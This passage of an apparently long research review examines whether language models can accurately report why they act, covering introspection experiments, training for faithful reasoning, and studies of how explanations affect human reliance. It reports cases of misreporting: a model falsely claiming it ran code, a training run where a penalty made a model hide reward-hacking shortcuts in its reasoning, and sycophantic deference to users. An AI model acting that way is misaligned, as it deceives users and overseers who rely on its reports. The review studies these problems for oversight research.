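| Outside model without this training, reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Qwen without this training, answering a follow-up question | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the same data | 0.684 |
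| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the same data | 0.647 |

The paper compares the observer with the two trained outsiders and treats the gap as evidence of privileged access. But both outsiders did far worse than an outside model without that training, so they are a poor guide to what an outsider can learn. Against the best outsider, the observer's lead falls from 0.223 to 0.079. The lead almost disappeared when both reasoned before answering, with the observer scoring 0.823 and the outside model GLM-5.3 scoring 0.822, although the researchers suspect that the different answer format lowered the observer's score.

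The observer's lead is still interesting because Qwen wrote the test transcripts without hidden reasoning, so there was no private reasoning to consult. The lead was largest on two tests with short answers. In one, a user asks whether someone was wrong not to tip when picking up food, and adds an opinion. The observer judges whether Qwen would have reached a different verdict without the opinion. In the other, Qwen estimates a quantity, such as the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The observer predicts whether the estimate would shift if money for a good or bad cause depended on it. These results fit the idea that a model has an advantage when it can simulate its own answer.

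In a further test, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about a response before Qwen had written it, such as whether it would open with a greeting or go straight to a joke. The observer got 63% right, GLM-5.3 48% and a trained outsider 43%. Qwen without observer training got 58% when the researchers asked about its own response, but 50% when they presented the conversation as text to judge from outside. Qwen had much the same information both times, so its advantage depended partly on how they asked.

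The researchers acknowledge that the observer may simply have learned to model Qwen's behaviour, as any predictor might. Sharing Qwen's weights helps with that, but this advantage does not show that the observer can report internal states that never affect Qwen's output.

### Noticing an injected concept

Another kind of experiment changes a model's internal state and tests whether the model notices. In 2025, Jack Lindsey tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. He told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and asked what it detected. While the model read this prompt, he added a pattern of activity that represented a concept to its activations. According to Singh and colleagues, some models detected injections with non-trivial accuracy and rarely reported one when nothing had been injected.

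An outsider who read only the prompt could not have known which trials had an injection, so a model needs access to something internal to succeed. But it could succeed by detecting only that its state was unusual, not that someone had altered it.

Singh and colleagues tested this by adding trials in which they left the activations alone and used the prompt to pressure the model, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. They could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used, but they reproduced his result in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both models also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed.

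The models did no better when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer. With one version of the instructions, Llama correctly identified 40% of the injections but wrongly attributed another 38% to the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. They also cite Lederman and Mahowald, who argue that models can detect that a concept was injected but cannot reliably name it.

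Singh and colleagues use a demanding definition of introspection, which requires a model to represent its own states as states. They do not claim that models lack introspection. A simple internal alarm that responded to unusual activity could give accurate reports without meeting the definition, and it would be enough for someone who wants a reliable warning.

To explain a decision, a model has to identify which of its many internal states affected the decision, and concept injection does not test that. A model might correctly report that the concept "apple" is active without being able to report whether it changed the answer.

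### Accurate reports that do not read the state

A report can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Someone asked for the temperature of a room can often answer well by checking the calendar instead of the thermometer. Heating the room and asking again would show which one they used.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent with small language models, training them to report internal values such as how active a certain neuron was at a certain word. After ordinary training, the reports closely tracked the natural values. Then the researchers overwrote a value while the model was running and asked for it again. For values in the model's later layers, at words well before the question, the reports were no better than chance.

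The models had apparently learned to infer the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. But for some values in early layers, close to the question, the reports did follow the change, with correlations as high as 0.86. When the researchers also overwrote values during training, the reports followed them much more reliably, though this improvement did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training.

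These values are far simpler than the reasons for a decision, but causal bypass could affect explanations in the same way. A model trained to say when a hint changed its answer might learn which questions are hard enough for hints to matter. It would then often be right without detecting the hint's effect in any particular case. If the signs of difficulty were visible in the text, an outsider could learn them too, which would fit Karvonen and colleagues' result. But even if the model predicted the hint's effect better than an outsider, that would not rule out causal bypass, because the model might rely on an internal clue that the outsider cannot see and that did not cause the answer.

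Models came closest to reporting the real causes of their choices in an experiment that Singh and colleagues describe. In it, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose things like refrigerators and holidays for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave different weights to five attributes, and the training examples showed the people's choices but never the weights. When asked in a separate conversation how heavily they weighted each attribute, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that drove their choices. Before this training, the models' answers to the same question showed almost no correlation, so common sense about what people want does not explain the result.

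Plunkett and colleagues note that training may have stored facts about the preferences, which the models looked up. If so, the reports would be partly accurate but would not come from observing any particular choice. Outsiders can also learn the weights if they can question the model enough times, as the researchers did when they estimated the weights from the models' choices to check the reports.

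## Can training make self-explanations more accurate?

Training can make a model much better at reporting that a planted hint changed its answer, and at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change its behaviour. It has done far less to improve a model's free-form explanations of why it did something. One attempt produced explanations that misled the strongest predictors.

To make a model's self-explanations more accurate, researchers change something in a prompt, see whether the answer changes, and train the model to give an account that agrees with the result. The usual ways of improving a model's writing are to show it good examples or to reward the versions that people prefer, but neither works well for self-explanations. Developers have no collection of correct explanations to use as examples, because the true causes of an answer are usually unknown, and people tend to prefer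 whatever sounds right.

### Rewarding reasoning that lets a predictor succeed

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turn the prediction test into a training method for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It has five steps:

1. They make pairs of questions. In one version of the method, the first question contains a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other version, a language model writes the second question, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of a mixture of minerals.
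2. The model answers both questions, writing out its reasoning each time.
3. A predictor reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, and guesses the model's answer to the second. If the guess is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the guess is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning, up to ten times, until the predictor succeeds. For hints, the instructions tell it to state outright that the hint influenced the answer.
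5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat for up to six rounds. The reward does not depend on whether the model should have followed the hint. A model can keep deferring to professors without losing reward if its explanations report this, but it gets less reward if it cites a hint that did not affect its answer.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b agrees with her, but would have said that eating it was wrong if she hadn't given her opinion. Before training, the model noted her opinion in its reasoning and then argued that eating the doughnut was a minor matter. (The paper states that this reasoning does not mention her opinion, but the printed transcript shows that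 it does.) After training, the model argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." A predictor can tell from this what the model would have answered without her opinion.

#### Large gains on hints

Hase and Potts score the hint tests by combining how often the predictor recognizes when a hint changed the answer with how often it recognizes when a hint did not.

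score = √(share of influential hints detected × share of other hints cleared)

A predictor that labels every hint as influential scores 0, because it never rules one out. The main reported gain from training is 35 points on this scale, and gpt-oss-120b gained between 31 and 48 points across four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence supports another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87%, while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%.

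Instructions were much less effective than training. Hase and Potts told a large Qwen model to give an exhaustive account of its reasoning, defined faithfulness for it, and described the test. With the best of these prompts, the model scored 25 points below the trained version. Having gpt-oss-120b reason for longer made little difference.

The rewriting step was important. Hase and Potts compared it with plain reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight versions of its reasoning and training favours the ones that succeed. Rewriting reached a score of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. Rewriting also scored higher on types of hint absent from the training data, at 81% against about 67%. This is probably because a model that rarely mentions hints seldom produces a good example to reward, whereas rewriting supplies one nearly every time. Reinforcement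 learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting kept it about the same, at 133, so reasoning does not have to be longer to be more faithful.

Larger models improved more with training. Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored about 35% before training. Afterwards, the smaller one scored 61% and the larger one 70%.

#### Small gains elsewhere

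The method largely failed on hints against an answer, such as a hidden note marking an option as incorrect. These hints changed the large Qwen model's answer in 18% of cases, close to the 22% for ordinary hints. But training raised the score on them only from 53% to 57%, while the score on ordinary hints rose from 34% to 72%. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. A medical model trained this way might report the influence of a note in a patient's file that suggested a diagnosis, but omit that of a note that ruled one out.

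For the more general questions written by a language model, training improved the predictor's accuracy by only about 2 points, and not at all on general-knowledge questions. This was a demanding test, because Hase and Potts kept only questions where the model and the predictor disagreed about the correct answer, so the predictor could not succeed by giving its own answer. They also trained separate models for hints and for general questions and saw no transfer from one to the other, which suggests that learning to admit a hint's influence is a narrower skill than explaining a decision.

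### Rewarding explanations that mention the right words

Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, to explain answers they had already given. The researchers inserted either a random word, such as "secretly", or an opinion, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. Half of the insertions changed the model's answer.

The researchers first tried supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce correct responses. They asked the model whether the inserted word had changed its answer, and the correct response was "yes" or "no". The models learned to answer this direct question fairly well. But when asked to explain their answers, the same models often wrote that the word had not affected their decision, even when it had.

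Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves. The model wrote 16 explanations for each question. An explanation earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. Training favoured explanations that scored better than the others for the same question. Because the data were balanced, a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would earn only half the possible reward.

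The table shows correlations with the insertions' actual influence. For the explanations, this is the Phi-CCT score described earlier.

| Model and insertion | "Yes" or "no", before training | "Yes" or "no", after supervised training | Explanations, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen, random words | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
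| Qwen, opinions | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

The highest score for explanations, 0.66, may be the result of a copying error. For opinions, the paper gives the same figures, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, and two different tasks are unlikely to produce results that match to three decimal places for both models. The scores for random words are safer evidence that the method works.

The trained models did well on sets of questions they had not seen, scoring up to 0.69, but what they learned transferred weakly between types of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.18 on opinions. Training on opinions did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues see Llama's 0.18 as a hint that it learned something about influence in general, but most of what the models learned was specific to the type of insertion.

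The researchers also looked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model could copy large parts of the question, which would make it more likely to include the right word, but they found no significant increase in copying. It could also write less, which would make it less likely to mention the wrong word, and the explanations did become shorter, especially when the model judged that the insertion had no effect. A shorter explanation can be more accurate about one word but give the reader less information overall. The reward did not measure this, because it depended only on whether a form of the inserted word appeared.

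### Training on investigations of real behaviour

Experiments with planted hints or inserted words each test one known influence. Karvonen and colleagues used a much wider variety of influences, taken from CHIVE's investigations of unexpected behaviour in ordinary chatbot conversations. They trained Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000 questions each about whether a particular edit would change their behaviour. For the misread script, the question would be whether renaming "max" and "min" would change the model's description of the range.

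Claude Opus investigated the smaller model's behaviour, so some of that model's improvement could have come from knowledge transferred from a stronger model. To rule this out for the larger model, the researchers used it to investigate its own behaviour.

Both models improved substantially on investigations they had not seen, including some based on conversations from an automated testing tool instead of real users. They performed almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training. They also improved at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answers, although no training examples targeted this skill. According to Karvonen and colleagues, no earlier training of this kind had carried over to a completely new setting.

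The improvement was uneven. When the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, Qwen3-8B always predicted before training that removing the hint would change the answer. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model never predicted a change before training, and afterward it predicted one in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had affected the answer.

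An explanation would be more useful than a prediction that a user can check by making the edit, because it could reveal a cause the user had not thought of.

#### Learning to write the explanation

The researchers therefore also trained the models to answer "why?" with the findings of an investigation. Each answer listed the causes the experiments supported, the edits that showed their effect, and the explanations the experiments had ruled out. The table shows how often, after this training, the models named a user's opinion as a cause of their verdict on a moral dispute.

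| Model | Blamed the opinion when it mattered | Blamed the opinion when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 61% | 31% |

Before training, the smaller model's explanations almost never mentioned the influence. Afterward they mentioned it nearly every time, whether or not it was real, which would look like an enormous improvement in honesty if only cases where the opinion affected the answer were counted. The larger model learned to some extent to distinguish cases where the influence was real from cases where it wasn't. Averaged over opinions and hints in exam questions, its accuracy rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 64%.

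Karvonen and colleagues also repeated their test with five predictors. The untrained models' explanations had not helped these predictors, but after training, the explanations helped the weakest ones and hurt the strongest. The trained models confidently named specific edits that would change their behaviour, but they were often wrong. The explanations may still have helped weak predictors because they had little else to base a guess on. Strong predictors already predicted well from the conversation, and the explanations led them to abandon some correct guesses.

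These tests may understate what the models learned, because an explanation can be correct without covering the edit that the predictor has to judge. When Karvonen and colleagues looked only at behaviours with one clear trigger, the trained models named that trigger more often than the untrained ones. But the same automated process had produced both the training data and the answers for this check, so the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

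### A separate observer

Ordinary training rewards a model for being helpful and agreeable, which may discourage it from reporting its mistakes. In one example from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, Qwen3.6-27B falsely tells a user that it has run some code, then repeats the claim when the user asks about it.

The researchers avoided this problem by adding a third role to conversations, an observer that answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant, so it can draw on the same internal computation, but it has its own labels in the transcript. The assistant never sees the questions put to the observer or its answers, so the researchers can train the observer purely for accuracy. In the example, the observer correctly reports that the assistant did not run the code.

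In the first stage of training, the observer learns from two kinds of examples. In one, it reads a user's message and predicts a fact about the assistant's reply. In the other, the researchers instruct the assistant to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer has to explain the reply without seeing the instruction.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the observer to reason before it answers. Some questions ask for the probability that an edit would produce a certain behaviour, and the reward is higher the closer the observer's estimate is to the measured rate. Others are multiple-choice questions about the assistant's next reply. The wrong options come from replies by four other models, so knowing how chatbots usually respond is not enough to pick the right one. Throughout both stages, extra training pulls the assistant back towards its original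 behaviour.

The observer averaged an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.776 for directly questioning the untrained assistant. Most of this lead did not depend on having a separate role, since the assistant itself scored 0.877 after equivalent training. It scored 0.864 after training for general honesty on examples that were not about its own behaviour.

The second stage was less successful than the first. It raised the observer's score from 0.719 to 0.823 when the observer reasoned before answering, but the observer still scored higher, at 0.907, when it answered immediately. The tests covered only one model and used questions with a fixed set of answers. The researchers did not measure whether the observer's free-form answers were accurate, so the results are better evidence that it can detect misbehaviour than that it can explain a model's decisions.

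### Reporting preferences that researchers already know

Plunkett and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown causes by setting in advance how much weight their models would learn to give each attribute when choosing refrigerators and holidays for imaginary people. They could then train a model to report its weights and check the reports directly. Hase and Potts note that such a report describes behaviour over a whole range of inputs, such as every choice between two flats, whereas most self-explanations cover a single decision.

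Training models to report their preferences requires researchers to know the true preferences, and nobody has a list of these for a model's ordinary decisions. Hase and Potts designed their method to need only the model's observed answers. Training on known preferences is more useful for finding out whether models can learn to describe their own decision rules at all.

### Becoming easier to predict without explaining better

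Training that rewards successful prediction can succeed by changing the model's answers. Suppose a model follows a planted hint on 35 of 100 questions and never mentions it. A predictor who assumes that hints make no difference will be right about the other 65. If training makes the model ignore hints, the same predictor will be right about all 100, even though the explanations are no better. Ignoring hints may be an improvement, but a model could also become predictable in a harmful way, for instance by rejecting every loan application.

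Training could also raise a predictor's score by making the model's answers easier to guess. Hase and Potts tested for this with a second predictor that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning. With hints, this predictor's score barely changed, so the large gains came from the reasoning. They also trained the model on some of its own answers to the second question of each pair, to keep those answers stable.

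The evidence is weaker for the small gain on general questions. On the two sets about everyday morality and law, the second predictor improved too, so the gain came from the model's answers. On the other two sets, the reasoning became more useful, but its contribution rose only from 1.5 points to 2.4 in one and from 1.5 to 3.0 in the other.

Karvonen and colleagues and the researchers who built the observer ran their main tests on behaviour they had recorded before training, so a trained model could not raise its score by behaving differently. But if training did change the model's behaviour, a high score would mean that it was good at describing how it had behaved before training.

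This problem applies more directly to Cheah and colleagues' study. They identified the influential insertions before training, never updated the list, and did not measure how much the models' answers changed. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores compare explanations with the original model's decisions or the trained model's. The authors acknowledge that some of the gain may come from changed decisions instead of better explanations.

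### Do old labels teach a model about its old self?

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that out-of-date training data can still teach a model to describe its current behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its response would change without part of the prompt, such as a hint or a statement of the user's role. The answers it was trained on came from its behaviour before training. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its ordinary responses as it learned, but some changed anyway.

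When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model gave the one that matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints in exam questions, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. A model that had only memorized what it was taught would have described its old behaviour in those cases. Without the penalty, the model's behaviour changed more, and its explanations fitted the old behaviour better than the new.

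Guo and colleagues looked for a cause inside the model by copying internal activity from one prompt to another. Changes that shifted the model's answer also tended to shift its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model used much of the same computation to answer and to explain. The explanations followed a fixed form that stated only whether the response would change and to what, so the result may not extend to explanations in the model's own words.

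The finding makes training more practical, because developers would not have to remeasure a model's behaviour after every slight change. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty, which kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged but did not improve its predictions. They suggest that developers could use the penalty to add self-explanation at the very end of training without disturbing the finished model's other behaviour.

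### What a reward can corrupt

Training a model's explanations can also change its answers. In Hase and Potts' experiments, accuracy on the original questions fell by 1 or 2 points. They think developers could avoid this drop by also rewarding correct answers.

Training the observer also changed the assistant, mostly for the better, despite extra training meant to prevent any change. When the researchers asked the new assistant directly about its behaviour, it scored 0.892 on average, up from 0.776 and close to the observer's 0.899. The observer's skill may have spread to the assistant, or the assistant's misbehaviour may have become more obvious. The second explanation is less likely to be the main one, because an outside model reading the transcripts improved only from 0.828 to 0.848. The gains were uneven, and most methods got worse at detecting cheating on coding tasks.

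An accident at Google shows how a reward can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts, meaning ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, was also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

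Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. That model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the first model to stop mentioning them. The incident happened in a small run that did not contribute to any released model. Google cites it as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

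The penalty and Hase and Potts' reward both act on written reasoning. Under the penalty, a model that took a shortcut scored better by not mentioning it, whereas the reward favours a model that followed a hint for disclosing it, because the predictor will otherwise guess wrong. Tying the reward to measured behaviour removes the most obvious reason to hide an influence.

A reward based on one predictor may still favour reasoning that happens to suit that predictor. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, explanations produced after training helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, so a developer who used only a weak predictor as the judge could reward confident mistakes.

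The researchers who built the observer also advise against using its reports to train the assistant. An assistant that lost reward whenever the observer reported a lie could learn to stop lying, but could also learn to lie in ways the observer does not detect.

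## Do explanations help people judge when to rely on a model?

Explanations help people judge when to rely on a model if they contain something the reader can check. Otherwise, they mostly make people more willing to accept the model's answer, right or wrong. In the most encouraging experiment, people who read a model's explanations answered logic questions more accurately than the model did.

### Predicting a model and judging its answers

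A person can predict a model's answer without knowing whether it is correct. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) separates three things a person can understand: which answers are correct, which answers the model gives, and where the two differ. A reader may learn about the model's answers from an explanation, but needs some idea of the correct answer to spot a mistake.

Suppose a model rates a patient high-risk and explains that blood pressure above 130 is dangerous. A reader can predict its rating of the next patient but can't tell whether 130 is a sensible threshold. Conversely, if a model answers that a maze has a way out and draws the route, the reader can check the route in seconds but learns almost nothing about what the model will answer for the next maze.

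*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that an explanation can help people predict a model's outputs but make them worse at correcting its mistakes. The study used a simple pricing formula instead of a language model. Participants estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with help from the formula. Some saw the formula itself, while others saw only its estimates. Participants who saw a short version, which used only floor area and the number of bathrooms, predicted its estimates best.

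Then the researchers showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this estimate less than people who couldn't, and the researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices. The difference almost disappeared when they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, so studying the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment.

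### Logic questions and picture puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus) reports three experiments in which people chose answers with an AI model's help. One used logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The other two used RAVEN puzzles, in which participants complete the pattern in a grid of shapes by picking the missing panel.

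For the LSAT questions, the researchers divided 80 people into four groups of 20. Everyone saw the model's answers to ten questions, six of them right and four wrong, and three of the groups also saw something else. Recovering from a wrong answer means rejecting it and choosing the correct one.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
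| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and a probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model alone scored 60%. People who read its explanations beat it by 12.5 points, while everyone else scored below it. The explanations made people more likely to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, though people still left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. The advantage in overall accuracy was statistically significant. It is less clear whether the advantage in correcting mistakes was, because the paper reports the same test statistic for both measures, which may be a copying error.

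These explanations differed from the ones people usually get because the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about every answer option and showed participants the text unedited. Participants who doubted the model's choice could use the explanations to compare it with the alternatives. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it does not show how well people would have done alone.

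Explanations did not improve accuracy on the picture puzzles. In one experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that had influenced the model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after people saw the answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Average confidence was 3.66 out of 5 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. As in Hong and Roth's study, where confidence also rose much more than accuracy, some of the increase in confidence may have come from looking at the same question again.

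The other puzzle experiment compared five groups of 20 people. Those without AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. People who read explanations recovered from the model's mistakes in 13 of 80 chances (16.2%), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5%) for people who saw a probability for each option. The differences in recovery across the four groups with AI were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

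Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups had help from different models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network that takes in a puzzle's panels and scores the possible answers. The researchers also chose the puzzles separately for each group, so that each saw six right answers and four wrong ones. DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to notice.

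An earlier version of the paper made stronger claims. It described a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations raise confidence and reliance without improving performance. It presented explanations as worse than probabilities on the puzzles. It also reported the highest accuracy for selective automation, a policy that accepts the model's answer when one option is clearly the most probable and otherwise keeps the person's answer.

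In the current version, Cohen and colleagues report that nothing they added to the model's answer significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles. They calculated selective automation's score of 69.5% from the answers of the group that saw probabilities, so they now describe it as a benchmark. Their main conclusion is that the best form of help depends on the task. It remains unclear what about the task matters, because they tested only two tasks, which also differed in the model and the style of explanation.

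### Why explanations persuade

The best evidence for the view that explanations mostly persuade comes from a larger experiment. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult yes/no questions with answers from an imaginary AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both.

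| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Agreement with wrong answers was high even without an explanation, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

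Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation was contradictory, but they still agreed 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have contributed to the difference.

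Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations also made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They asked 301 people to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models, were correct. Given one right answer and one wrong one, people who read long explanations rated the right one higher 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw only a statement of how sure the model was.

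Readers may take fluent writing as a sign that the model is competent. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people DeepSeek-R1's answers to maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They asked whether the accompanying text helped people understand how the AI had reached its answer. Readers said yes for 83.0% of the explanations that argued for the answer, even though a different model had written these afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning that R1 had written before answering.

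When readers found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted its answer 86.7% of the time and judged it correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they judged the answer correctly 66.7% of the time. Confusing reasoning may have been a useful warning, since most of the answers that came with it were wrong.

Many people also mistake a justification for an account of what the model did. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine thought at least some of its responses described how it had reached its answers, often because the responses cited sources or set out steps. Three people who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected this reading.

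People's ratings of their own trust and understanding are weak evidence that an explanation has helped them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) gave 128 people technical charts that explain an AI system's decisions, with or without a language model's description of the chart. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points, on scales of 1 to 5. The study did not test whether people understood the systems better or trusted them in the right cases. Chen and colleagues similarly found that convincing explanations were no more precise than less convincing ones.

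### When the reader can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the opposing case that an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets people verify the answer. In the paper's maze example, people who aren't shown a route must either trust the model or solve the maze themselves. If the model draws its route, they can quickly confirm a correct one and save their effort for the mazes where the route fails.

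Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In the five where it did, a person and an AI working together outperformed either one alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw just the AI's answer and its confidence, without an explanation. But Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted the studies, and it is easy to judge an explanation checkable after learning that it succeeded.

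The LSAT experiment complicates their classification. Based on an earlier study, they count written explanations of logic questions among those that people can't check. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that study, and those explanations helped people much less than ChatGPT-5's did. So whether people can check an answer may depend on how the explanation is written as well as on the task.

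A variation on the maze, in which the model has to say which of three exits is nearest, suggests why. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the route to the chosen exit will not help much, because the reader can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Drawing the shortest route to each exit would let the reader compare them. ChatGPT-5 commented on every answer option, which is more like drawing all three routes.

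Palod and colleagues tested a similar idea by giving some participants arguments both for and against the model's answer. The participants had finished high school but could not easily solve the problems. Each saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
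| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's figures, people told right answers from wrong ones better with every type of explanation than with none, although the paper concludes that only the arguments for and against really helped. Without an explanation, people accepted right answers 6 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The gap was 21 points with either the arguments for and against or the full reasoning, and 15 or 16 points with the other two types. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the paper calls false trust, was also highest without an explanation. Each group had 25 people and the paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons, so the ranking of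 the types is uncertain. People did accept the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, which matters most when a mistake would do serious harm.

Sources also let readers check an answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. The links all worked and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, which is not always true of chatbots' sources. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though more careful people may also have been more likely to click.

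An explanation can help a reader check an answer without being faithful. Claude's inaccurate account of carrying the 1, for example, still lets a reader check the sum. Fok and Weld think that for a single decision, being able to check the answer matters more than faithfulness. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to learn over time where a model goes wrong.

Some answers can't be checked when the model gives them, however good the explanation. For example, nobody can confirm today that a defendant will reoffend. A reader may also lack the knowledge to check an answer. Truss and colleagues cite a radiology study in which a model's chain-of-thought explanations led to more accurate diagnoses than its standard output did. A radiologist can compare such an explanation with the scan, but most patients could not.

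#### Telling the reader how sure the model is

When readers can't check a model's answer, an explanation could include a warning that the answer may be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with the wording "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and people's confidence rose and fell accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the probability the model had assigned to its answer, people were better at judging which answers were right.

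However, participants' own answers did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

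### How often the model is wrong

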